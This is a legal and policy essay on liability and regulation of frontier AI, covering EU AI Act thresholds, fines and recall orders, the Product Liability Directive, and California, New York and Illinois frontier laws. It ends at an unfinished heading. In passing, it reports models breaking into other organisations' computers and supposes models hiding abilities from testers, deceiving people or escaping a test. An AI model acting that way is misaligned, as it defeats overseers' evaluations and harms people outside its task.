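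Annex XIII of the Act lists what the Commission should consider in this decision. *Catastrophic Liability* quotes criteria such as the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), the training data, benchmark results, and how autonomously the model can work. The Act also presumes a large market impact if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model, a threshold similar to one of the Digital Markets Act's tests for gatekeepers. A provider's safety record is not on the list. *Catastrophic Liability* argues that most of the criteria give little idea of what would lead the Commission to designate a model.

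The European Commission's *Article 52* requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks after its model meets the capability condition, or after the provider learns that it will. A company that has planned a training run of 2 × 10^25 operations may therefore have to notify the Commission before the run is finished.

With its notification, the provider may argue that its model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk. The Commission's 2025 guidelines require this argument to rest on the model's capabilities, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). For example, a company might show that an expensive training run produced a mediocre model. If it fails to persuade the Commission, the model stays classified as posing systemic risk. A provider whose model the Commission designated under Annex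 XIII can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only if it has new reasons.

### Duties that need judgement

Providers of these models must test them with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. They must assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, as activeMind.legal's *Article 55* sets out. They must also protect their models against cyberattacks. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists the large-scale harms that concern the Commission, including chemical and biological incidents, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control over a model.

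These duties apply to careful and careless providers alike. But most of them require judgement, unlike a rule that fixes the distance between an explosives store and the nearest house. The Commission can easily check whether a provider sent its notification on time, but to decide whether the provider reduced a risk sufficiently, it has to ask roughly what a competent and careful provider would have done.

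Independent experts wrote a voluntary Code of Practice to make the duties more specific. The Commission and the member states have accepted it as an adequate way to show compliance, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. A provider that doesn't sign must show compliance another way.

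The duties apply to models on the EU market. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, this can include a model a company uses only internally, if the use is essential to a service it provides to others or affects the rights of people in the EU. A model a Californian company is still testing in its own laboratory may meet neither condition, even if the test is dangerous.

### What 10^25 operations catches and misses

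A common way to estimate training compute is to multiply the number of parameters by the number of tokens (pieces of words) in the training data, and then by six. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, released in 2024, had 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. That comes to about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, almost four times the threshold.

DeepSeek-V3, released by a Chinese company later the same year, activated only 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Its training therefore took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the threshold. The Act's presumption covered the Llama model but not DeepSeek-V3, even though DeepSeek-V3 generally did better in DeepSeek's own tests.

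Both models are now old, but the problem has grown. As training methods improve, a developer can reach a given level of ability with less computing power. Companies have also bought more and better chips, so even models well behind the leaders now exceed the threshold. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that in April 2026 experts expected tens of models to pass it within months.

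Distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model to imitate a large model's answers, makes the threshold easier to avoid. In 2025 DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, most of them produced with its R1 model, to train a 32-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The resulting model scored 72.6 per cent on a difficult mathematics test. A version that DeepSeek trained from the same starting model by trial and error scored 47 per cent.

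Alibaba's model originally took about 3.5 × 10^24 operations to train. Even if a regulator added the 3.3 × 10^24 used for DeepSeek-V3, on which R1 was built, the total would be about 7 × 10^24, still below the threshold. Under the Commission's guidelines, a smaller variant of a general-purpose model also counts as general-purpose, but this status brings only the basic duties, such as technical documentation and a copyright policy, not the duties for systemic risk.

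Small changes to a published model can similarly fall outside the rules. Under the guidelines, a company that modifies somebody else's model generally counts as a new provider only if the change uses more than a third of the original training compute, but removing a model's safeguards can take far less.

Training compute also doesn't measure the computing power used after training. Suppose a model has a 1 per cent chance of finding a serious flaw in a bank's software each time it tries. If the attempts are independent and the user can check whether one has worked, 300 attempts give about a 95 per cent chance of success (1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.95). A user who can run 300 attempts is much more dangerous than a user who can run a single attempt, even though the model and its training compute are the same.

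*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* argues that Article 51 could cover such gains only by stretching its wording on computation used for training. This criticism applies to the computing power a model uses when it answers, but not to the further training that teaches it to reason, since that is still training. The essay also points out that the Act regulates models, while much of the danger may come from agents and other systems built around them. It was written in early 2025, when some researchers thought larger training runs were producing smaller gains, but its criticism of the threshold does not depend on whether they were right.

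The Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, a measure it adopts itself that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object. France and Germany have pushed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on their companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supports a revision. In May 2026 the Commission's website described the threshold as under review.

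Raising the compute threshold would free some outdated models from duties they hardly need, but it would also exempt more efficient and dangerous models. Lowering it would have the opposite effects. Compute works better as a reason to notify the Commission than as the final test of which providers have the duties. The Act allows for this, because providers can contest the presumption and the Commission can designate models below the threshold. However, *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* predicts that the presumption will become a firm cutoff in practice, because the AI Office has too few resources to examine every model. The Commission could avoid that by testing popular smaller models, especially distilled ones, and designating any that prove dangerous.

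### Fines require fault

Under Article 101 of the AI Act, the European Commission may fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. But the Commission must find that the provider "intentionally or negligently" broke the Act's rules, withheld information, refused access to a model for an evaluation or ignored a corrective measure.

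The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, does not state this condition so plainly. In *Deutsche Wohnen SE v Staatsanwaltschaft Berlin* (2023), the Court of Justice of the EU had to decide whether the condition exists. Deutsche Wohnen is a property company whose group held about 163,000 homes. In 2017 Berlin's data protection authority found that the group was storing tenants' personal data in an electronic archive with no clear safeguards for deleting data it no longer needed. The authority told the company to delete the files by the end of the year, and the company replied that technical and legal obstacles made this impossible. In 2019 the authority fined the company about €14.4 million for intentional violations.

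A Berlin court rejected the fine because German law allowed one only if an identified person in the company's management had committed an offence. The EU's judges held that Germany could not add this condition. A company is responsible for anybody who acts on its behalf in the course of its business, and the authority can fine it without identifying the person at fault.

The judges then considered whether the company itself had to be at fault. The German, Estonian and Norwegian governments argued that each country could decide, as did the Council, which represents the EU's national governments. The court disagreed because the GDPR requires authorities to consider whether a violation was intentional or negligent when they set a fine, and does not mention fines without fault. It added that different national rules would give people uneven protection and distort competition. The court therefore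 held that only an intentional or negligent violation can lead to a fine. Pingen (2024), in *ECJ Clarifies GDPR Administrative Fines*, reports a similar judgment from the same day.

The fault requirement is not very demanding. An authority can fine a company that "could not be unaware of the infringing nature of its conduct", even if the company did not realise it was violating the GDPR. Its directors need not have known about the matter. The court borrowed this test from competition law. It had ruled in *Schenker* (2013), one of the cases it cited, that companies could not escape a cartel fine by showing that their lawyers had wrongly told them their conduct was legal.

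The same test probably applies to the AI Act, given the similar wording, but the court has not yet ruled on this. A provider that trained a very large model and never told the Commission would find it hard to claim that it could not have known better. A provider whose safety tests missed a flaw would have a better argument, especially if most experts had considered its methods adequate. If its own engineers had warned that the tests were poor, it could not defend itself by saying that the warning never reached the directors.

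The Commission must prove fault, whereas Canadian law makes the accused prove that it took care. Companies hold most of the evidence, but the Commission can demand documents and access to the model, and can fine a provider that deliberately or carelessly fails to cooperate. These powers partly make up for the lack of a rule like Canada's.

### Orders do not

Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the Commission can also ask a provider to reduce a risk, restrict access to a model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. The article allows these measures where they are "necessary and appropriate" and does not mention intention or negligence. If a carefully tested model turned out to have hidden some of its abilities from its testers, the Commission could act even though nobody was to blame.

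Article 93 is oddly drafted. The Commission can demand that a provider reduce a risk only after an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern, but the article sets no such condition for ordering the model's withdrawal. A court would probably still require a withdrawal to be proportionate to the danger. The power to demand compliance refers to the duties on documentation and legal representatives, but not to the safety duties in Article 55.

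Although the article uses the word "requests", a provider that intentionally or negligently fails to comply can be fined. Fault is much easier to prove in such a case because the provider has received a specific instruction.

Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) reports that Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam expects corrective orders to outnumber large fines in the first year, and thinks that having to stop using a system could hurt a company more than a one-time penalty. Even so, it is reasonable to require fault for a fine, which punishes past conduct, but not for a withdrawal order, which prevents future harm. A dangerous model can cause that harm even if its developer was careful.

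### The AI Office starts asking questions

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on August 2, 2026, and sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the requests to August 24, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives August 29.

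Mondaq describes two sets of requests. One covered security, independent evaluations and how providers monitor their models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published the required summary of their training data nor joined informal talks with the Office.

The Commission's tone hardened in September, after OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their models broke into other organisations' computers. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier, who told providers to "get their house in order" and said that the Commission could recall models "in extreme cases". In October the commissioner responsible, Henna Virkkunen, discussed the requests at a summit in Dublin. According to *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), which relies on a Euronews report, the Office had questioned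 both companies because it considered the documents they volunteered to be insufficient. Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents.

Asking questions is a sensible start, because the Office must know what a provider did before it can judge whether the provider was negligent. But it does nothing for people who have already suffered harm. According to Help Net Security, the public complaints tool excludes the duties of model providers. An ordinary person injured by a model also can't use the separate route for companies that build products on it, described in the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), or the one that lets insiders report anonymously.

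The American law professor Margot Kaminski had criticised risk regulation for this kind of gap in *Regulating the Risks of AI* (2023). She argues that it usually isn't designed to compensate injured people, and that it loses the feedback courts provide when they hear what went wrong. In her view, regulators who take this approach also tend to assume that society will use a technology, so they try to fix it rather than ask whether anyone should use it at all. She adds that risk regulation handles measurable harms best and can make political choices look technical.

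### Compensation for defective software

The EU addresses compensation mainly through Directive 2024/2853, the new Product Liability Directive. It replaces a 1985 law and applies to products placed on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026. The old rules still apply to earlier products, although a substantial modification can bring an earlier product under the new rules.

The directive states that software is a product, whether it runs on a customer's phone or on the developer's servers. American courts have not yet settled whether software is a product. The directive treats the provider of an AI system as its manufacturer, and a company can be liable as a component maker if its defective model is part of another firm's product. Free and open-source software is exempt only if it is developed or supplied outside a commercial activity.

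A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A court considers factors such as foreseeable uses, the product's ability to keep learning after it is sold, and any recall by a regulator. The court doesn't have to find that the manufacturer was careless.

Suppose an AI agent that controls a family's heating switches off the boiler during a January frost, and a grandmother develops hypothermia. She must prove that the agent was defective, that she suffered harm and that the defect caused it. The directive helps her in several ways:

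- If her claim is plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company does not comply, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- The court also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.
- Once she has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused her illness if the illness is typical of such a defect.
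- If technical complexity still makes the proof excessively difficult, she need only show that a defect, or its link to her illness, is likely.

The company can rebut each of these presumptions. The second resembles Ramakrishnan's proposal for models that clearly malfunction, but he would let a jury infer carelessness, while the directive presumes a defect.

### Defects that nobody could discover

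A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. This defence brings back part of the fault inquiry, but the standard is much stricter than reasonable care. In *Commission v United Kingdom* (1997), a case about the 1985 law, the Court of Justice held that the standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible when the product went into circulation, not the usual practice in the industry.

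AI developers may rely on this defence often, since nobody fully understands why models behave as they do. But a defect can be discoverable even if nobody can explain it. If an outside researcher had already found a sequence of messages that made the heating agent ignore the temperature, the company could not establish the defence by showing that nobody knew why the messages worked. The company would have a better case if the flaw appeared only after millions of households had connected the agent to other software.

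The new directive also extends the relevant period beyond the date of sale for as long as the manufacturer controls the product. A company that runs its model on its own servers must therefore keep up with new discoveries, and can be liable for failing to supply a necessary safety update.

Member states may deny manufacturers this defence by keeping existing rules that do so or, if the public interest justifies it, by introducing new ones for particular categories of product. A government that wanted developers to pay for surprising failures as well as foreseeable ones could use this option for frontier models. Ramakrishnan's objection that strict liability discourages useful releases would then apply more strongly.

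### Who cannot claim

Only natural persons can claim under the directive, and only for certain losses. The following examples assume that the claimant can prove that there was a defect and that the defect caused the harm.

| What happens | Does the directive help? |
|---|---|
| A companion chatbot contributes to a teenager's diagnosed depression | Yes, because medically recognised psychological harm counts |
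| An agent permanently deletes a family's photographs | Yes, because the directive covers private data |
| An agent deletes an architecture firm's drawings | No, because companies cannot claim and the data was professional |
| A fraudster uses a chatbot to empty a pensioner's bank account | No, because the loss is purely financial |
| A recruitment program rejects a woman because of her sex | No, because discrimination alone does not count |
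| A model shuts down a hospital's computers | The hospital cannot claim, but an injured patient may be able to |

A company can also avoid liability by proving that it never placed the product on the market or put it into service. If a model escaped from a test before its release, people it injured might have to rely on other laws.

Member states had until December 9, 2026, to write the directive into national law. The German cabinet, for example, approved a bill in December 2025. Delay matters because a directive does not by itself let one private party sue another, as the Court of Justice held in *Faccini Dori* (1994). A victim in a country that missed the deadline might have to rely on the old national law or seek damages from the government for the delay. Judges must interpret the old law in line with the directive as far as they can.

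### The directive that Brussels withdrew

In 2022 the Commission had also proposed an AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. Claimants would usually still have had to prove that a company had broken a relevant duty of care, but a court could then have presumed, under certain conditions, that the breach caused the harmful output. The proposal could have helped some people whom the Product Liability Directive excludes, such as the woman rejected by the recruitment program.

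The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposed AI Liability Directive because it saw no prospect of agreement. Technology companies had opposed the proposal, and several governments doubted it was needed alongside the Product Liability Directive.

Some critics had wanted a stronger law. In 2020 the European Parliament called for strict liability and compulsory insurance for those who operate high-risk AI systems. Philipp Hacker's 2024 study for the Parliament recommended a wider law on software liability that would also cover general-purpose AI. Andrea Bertolini's *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* (2025), also written for the Parliament, criticised the withdrawn proposal for relying on fault and recommended strict liability for high-risk systems.

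Bertolini's criticism is persuasive in the architecture firm's case, because the firm would still have had to show that somebody was careless. But making a developer pay for every fraud that a customer commits with its model would be harder to justify. People not covered by the Product Liability Directive can still use national law, but they usually have to prove fault, and they can no longer expect common European rules to help them do it.

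### How much of Kaminski's objection remains

The Product Liability Directive addresses much of Kaminski's complaint about compensation. The grandmother with hypothermia could sue without waiting for the AI Office or showing that anybody was careless. The two laws may also reinforce each other. A recall under the AI Act would be evidence of a defect, and a court might presume a defect from a breach of the Act if it accepted that the rule was a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of injury. Evidence from lawsuits could also help the Commission decide which models to examine.

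But the directive does little about the harms that Kaminski thinks risk regulation handles worst. Discrimination and loss of privacy are hard to measure in money, and neither is enough by itself for a person to claim under the directive. It also does little about widespread disruption, because most of the losses would fall on businesses.

A right to compensation also cannot resolve her complaint that risk regulation accepts a technology in advance. The EU prohibits some uses of AI. Help Net Security notes that from December 2026 these will include systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit images of people without their consent. For frontier models, however, the Act requires the provider to assess and reduce the risks, and the Commission normally does not consider whether a model should be available until the provider has decided to release it.

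## State laws for the largest AI developers

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law that mainly requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety plan and follow it. California's legislature had first tried a stricter approach.

### The bill that California's governor vetoed

California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024, covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of computing power to train. As Ball and Ramakrishnan summarise it, a developer would have had to submit a plan for testing its models and reducing the risk of "critical harms", such as mass casualties or more than $500 million of damage. It would also have had to take reasonable care to avoid those harms, and the attorney general could have sued if it did not. The bill covered developers regardless of fault, but its central duty of reasonable care was close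 to the one negligence law already imposes.

For a violation that caused death, injury or property damage, the penalty could have reached 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or 30 per cent for a repeat violation. If that computing power had cost $200 million, the maximum would have been $20 million for a first violation and $60 million for a repeat.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it covered models based on their cost and size, regardless of whether anyone used them for something risky, such as making critical decisions or handling sensitive data. He also warned that smaller, specialised models could be just as dangerous.

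The first objection is weak when the danger is that a model helps someone design a virus, because that person will not disclose the purpose. The second objection is stronger. In the same month, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that beat many larger ones at mathematics and coding. According to Ball and Ramakrishnan, SB 1047 almost certainly would not have covered it.

Newsom asked a group of experts for advice. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) recommended more transparency, outside evaluation and protection for whistleblowers. They considered thresholds imperfect but necessary, and advised legislators to allow both the measure and the cutoff to be changed. Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53, in September 2025.

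### Three similar laws

New York's RAISE Act originally had a trigger like SB 1047's, based on computing power and a training cost of $100 million. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would also have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul complained that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed it in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it, and in March 2026 she signed amendments that brought it close to California's law. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final version also lowered the fines.

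Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, the first state law to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026).

The table below draws on the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, and the New York State Senate's *Section 1427* (2026), which lists violations of the RAISE Act. The Illinois reporting deadline and good-faith exception come from the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the engrossed bill, which is an earlier text than the one the governor signed.

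| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027, with audits from 2028 |
| Trigger for the full duties | A model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and revenue above $500 million in the previous year | The same, for models developed or operated in New York; academic research is exempt | The same as California |
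| Main duties | Publish a safety framework and follow it; publish a report on each new frontier model; report serious incidents within 15 days | Similar, but report incidents within 72 hours and help pay for oversight | Similar, but report incidents within 72 hours and hire an independent auditor every year |
| What counts as a breach | A missing or inadequate document, a false statement, an unreported incident, or failure to follow its own framework | The same | The same, or failure to have an audit |
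| State of mind | Irrelevant, except that a false statement is excused if it was made in good faith and was reasonable | The section on violations mentions none | The same as California |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

Fault matters only for false statements. A false statement is excused only if it was both sincere and reasonable, so carelessness is enough for a penalty. For example, a company might wrongly announce that its model cannot help anybody make a biological weapon. It has an excuse if it relied on thorough tests that later turned out to be flawed, but probably not if it relied on tests of an older model, even sincerely.

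The other breaches require no fault. If a company promises in its framework to test every model before using it internally, and its engineers forget one, the company has failed to follow its framework even if it had a good system of checks. None of the penalty clauses contains a due-diligence defence like Canada's. A court could consider the company's care only when setting the penalty, which depends on how severe the violation was.

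Incident reports are different because the deadline depends on what the developer knows. In California it runs from when the developer discovers the incident, and in Illinois from when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred. A developer that monitors its models badly will therefore miss fewer deadlines than one that monitors them well, because it will learn of fewer incidents.

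All three laws also leave a gap for developers that have trained a frontier model but earn $500 million or less. In California and Illinois, these developers must still publish a short report on each new frontier model and report serious incidents. But the main penalty clause in each law applies only to large frontier developers.

The penalties are small relative to a large developer's revenue. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes. Under the European Union's AI Act, the same company could face a fine of $600 million, though the Commission would first have to prove intent or negligence. A penalty without fault is easier to defend when it is this low, but a company that objects to a duty may prefer to pay the penalty.

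### Must the safety plan be any good?

In *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) claims that no existing law requires a developer's safety practices to address the risks adequately. ARI repeated this criticism of state laws in August 2026 in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, its own plan for a federal law.

The claim is right about these three state laws. California requires a framework to describe how the developer approaches ten subjects, including dangerous capabilities, cybersecurity and the internal use of its models, but sets no minimum for any of them. It would be hard to show that a developer had broken a promise to consider outside testing "where appropriate", whereas a developer that promised outside testing of every model could be fined for missing one. The law therefore gives cautious developers a reason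 to leave out the most useful commitments.

A developer can also weaken its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Publicity may discourage this, since customers and journalists can compare the two versions. ARI says that each of the three leading developers has retreated from or worked around its safety commitments in the past two years, which suggests that publicity is not enough.

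The claim is too broad as a statement about all law. The EU's AI Act requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks, and the Commission can decide that a provider has not done enough. American negligence law also requires reasonable care, and SB 53 leaves that duty in place. But American courts normally consider whether a developer's precautions were adequate only after somebody has been hurt. The ban on releasing unreasonably risky models, which would have let New York act earlier, does not appear in the RAISE Act's final list of violations.

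ARI would have a federal regulator set minimum standards and examine whether a developer follows its framework and whether the framework is good enough. It would let private auditors help check compliance but never judge the framework itself, because deciding how much risk to accept is a matter of public policy. This division is sensible, though the regulator would need to hire people who understand the models as well as the developers do.

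### Who checks, and what the developer gets in return

Illinois gives its auditors only the first task. Under the engrossed bill, the auditor must have experience with specialists in frontier safety, and neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may not make the auditor's payment depend on the audit's result, and must let the auditor read unredacted documents. The auditor reports whether the developer substantially complied with the law, describes any material deviations and assesses the developer's internal controls. The developer must then publish a redacted version of the report within 30 days.

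The developer still chooses and pays the auditor, who may want to be hired again next year. Under ARI's plan, the developer would eventually choose one auditor for each type of risk and the government would assign another, which would make a lenient auditor easier to spot.

Under the engrossed bill, injured people keep their existing legal remedies, even against a developer with a good audit, but the bill gives them no right to sue for a violation of the Act itself. A bad audit may help them prove negligence, because the public report could show that the developer knew about a weakness before the accident.

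*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that private bodies, authorised by the government, certify that developers meet a heightened standard of care. Developers could choose whether to take part, and those that did would gain protection from tort claims over their customers' misuse of the models. Several bodies could compete, so that different approaches could be tried without the government having to pick one in advance.

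California's SB 813 and AB 1405, both signed in September 2026, concern this kind of outside checking. SB 813, as introduced in 2025, resembled Ball's plan because it would have given a certified developer a defence in some injury lawsuits. AB 1405 began as a bill requiring AI auditors to enrol with a state agency.

Legal protection gives developers a strong incentive to accept certification, but it can limit injured people's ability to sue. If a certifier overlooks a weak safeguard and a criminal exploits it, the victim may be able to sue only the criminal. Certifiers could also compete for business by setting weaker requirements. Ball's proposal includes measures to prevent this, and a legislature could add another by withdrawing the protection if a developer withheld relevant test results from its certifier.

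### The case for regulating the company

Ball had also argued that frontier AI law should cover companies rather than models, and he developed the idea with Ramakrishnan. They object to model-based triggers partly because training compute is a weak guide to danger. Another problem is that a law that counts operations must define which ones count. For example, it must specify whether to include the computing power used when one model writes training data for another, when a training run fails and has to restart, or when a model keeps learning after its release.

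SB 53 counts computing power used for later fine-tuning but does not address the other questions. Two states with the same threshold could answer them differently, and a developer could arrange its training to stay just below the threshold.

A trigger based directly on dangerous abilities would avoid this counting. But Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that it would give developers a reason not to look for such abilities. Researchers also disagree about how to measure many of these abilities, which may first emerge during training, when they are hardest to assess.

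Some dangers do not come from any one model. A foreign government might steal a training method and use it to build its own model, or an employee might sabotage a company's safety systems. Two models may also be more dangerous together. For example, a capable agent that lacks information about making viruses might get it from a much weaker model at the same company.

Regulating the uses of AI has different problems. A hospital or bank that uses a model cannot easily discover that it learned to deceive people during training. Rules on use can also cover far more businesses than rules for developers. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite a Texas bill, HB 1709, which would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI that materially affected people's access to jobs and services. A shop that advertised a vacancy on social media might have needed an impact assessment because the site's algorithm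 decides who sees the advertisement.

An AI model that runs on its developer's servers is more like a bank's services than a drug company's pills. A pill that has left the factory does not normally become more dangerous because the manufacturer neglects its safety procedures, but a bank's services can become risky overnight if its internal controls fail. A model can also become riskier long after its release, because the developer can change it and attackers can find new ways around its safeguards.

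One suggested trigger would cover any company that spent more than $1 billion on advanced general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Frontier companies change more slowly than their models, and their spending is easier for officials without technical training to follow.

They do not choose a set of duties. The lightest version would require disclosure, such as a regular report on any dangerous new abilities the company had found and how it had tested for them. Reporting on a regular schedule avoids arguments about whether an updated model is a "new" one, though the company would also have to disclose major decisions between reports. A stricter law could require a chief risk officer who reports to the board, or independent auditors for the riskiest decisions. The strictest version would require licences and continuous inspection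 like those for nuclear plants.

The state laws already combine model-based and company-based regulation. They cover a company because of a model it develops, but then require a framework that addresses security, internal governance and internal use. Ball and Ramakrishnan thought such a mixture could be a sensible intermediate step.

### A laboratory with almost no customers

A hypothetical new laboratory has raised several billion dollars from investors. In one year it spends $1.4 billion on research and development, including $400 million on training, and trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations. It sells access to a few companies for $30 million, and no larger company controls the laboratory.

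Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending trigger covers the laboratory, and so does ARI's, which requires a model trained with at least 10^26 operations and at least $100 million of training costs in the past year. But the laboratory is not a large frontier developer under SB 53, because its revenue is far below $500 million. It must publish a short report on its model but does not need a safety framework, and the attorney general cannot use the Act's penalty clause against it.

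The next year, the laboratory's researchers find a more efficient method and train a better model with only 8 × 10^25 operations. The laboratory remains a frontier developer in California because of its earlier model, but the new model is below the threshold, so the laboratory can release it without publishing even the short report. If the laboratory still spends more than $1 billion, the spending trigger covers everything it does, including the new model.

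The laboratory would meet SB 53's revenue threshold if a large technology company bought control of it, because the law adds together the revenues of affiliated companies, but the purchase would not make the model any more dangerous. Revenue measures how easily a company can afford to comply, and it measures even that poorly for a laboratory with billions from investors. Spending on AI is the better measure for safety law.

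### Evasion, small firms and entrenchment

A company could try to avoid a spending trigger by splitting its research among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already know how to treat related companies as one, for example in banking and labour law. There are also so few frontier developers that an attempt would be obvious. This is convincing for subsidiaries, but their sample wording does not mention affiliates, so a legislature should borrow California's definition. Accounting is a harder problem, because a company that also runs a search engine could argue that half of its AI spending was for search, and the regulator would need access to its accounts to dispute this.

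Small firms with capable models are a more serious problem. Suppose a company with 40 employees uses a large model's answers to train a small one that can help design a virus. The company might spend $20 million and stay below every American threshold discussed here. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that a spending trigger could miss such companies and admit that they don't have a very good solution.

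If only a few such companies existed, a second set of rules could cover them. If there were thousands, governments might consider restricting who may possess or use powerful models, which would threaten personal liberty and might not work without international cooperation. Ball and Ramakrishnan are more confident about strengthening critical infrastructure against attack. They argue that the largest developers would still need special rules, since the most advanced models would create their own risks and also help defend against attacks.

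California's legislature recognised the same problem in SB 53, which states that models from smaller companies may one day pose catastrophic risks and that new legislation may then be needed. From 2027 a state department must recommend each year whether to update the definitions, but only the legislature can change them. A narrow rule for dangerous capabilities, whoever developed them, would be a useful addition. It would have to reward small companies for testing their models, or they would avoid testing so as not to find out that the rule applied to them.

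The third objection is that regulation entrenches the companies it covers. The Daily Herald reported that OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois bill, which could suggest that they expected it to burden their rivals. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that a high threshold spares start-ups, which reduces the pressure towards concentration. This answer works for disclosure and audits, which cost little compared with $1 billion of research, but it works less well for licences. A challenger would need a licence just as it became large enough to compete, while established developers would have had years to learn what the regulator wanted. A legislature that wants strict duties could phase them in as spending rises.

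### Attempts to override the states

Some federal politicians want to replace state AI laws or stop states from passing them. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Later that year President Donald Trump issued an executive order aimed at limiting state AI regulation, in which he told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state laws in court. Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* mentions the order as background to New York's law. A president cannot cancel a state law by executive order, so state AI laws remain binding unless Congress overrides them or a court strikes them down.

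A challenger could argue that one state is regulating business throughout the country. The Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), when it upheld California's ban on selling pork from closely confined pigs, although most of the farmers were in other states. An argument based on free speech may be stronger. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court held that California probably could not make social media companies report how they define and handle categories such as hate speech. A developer could argue that a duty to publish a framework similarly forces it to give opinions on a disputed subject. A duty to tell an emergency agency that a model has escaped control would be easier to defend, because the report is factual and confidential.

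Congress could settle the matter, and SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it. ARI reported in summer 2026 that a Senate committee planned to consider frontier AI legislation, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had each published a blueprint for a federal law.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) emphasises that the three frontier laws share the same core template, and a developer could write one framework for all of them. California and Illinois also let developers meet their incident-reporting duties by following an equivalent federal standard, if the state has approved it. This overlap weakens the usual argument for a single national law, which is that companies cannot follow fifty different ones. Levi and colleagues, however, describe an emerging patchwork of state laws.

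ARI wants Congress to override state law only if the federal standards are strong, and only on the subjects those standards cover. Under its plan, a developer that met the federal standards could skip equivalent or weaker state requirements, which would remove most of the duplication. States could still demand more. A federal law that required only published frameworks and barred states from going further would be worse than the present arrangement, because developers would not have to undergo the audits that Illinois will require from 2028.

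## US government holds on model releases

California, New York and Illinois can fine a developer for not having a safety plan or for breaking it, but their frontier laws do not let officials keep a model off the market. In June 2026 the federal government, without a statute written for the purpose, forced Anthropic to withdraw two models and asked OpenAI to limit the release of one of its own.

In August, ARI claimed that the Trump administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". ARI is right that the criteria are unspecified, but its description fits one of these cases better than the other. Anthropic received a legal order covering models it had already released, while OpenAI agreed to a request made before its release.

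### Why Fable 5 disappeared

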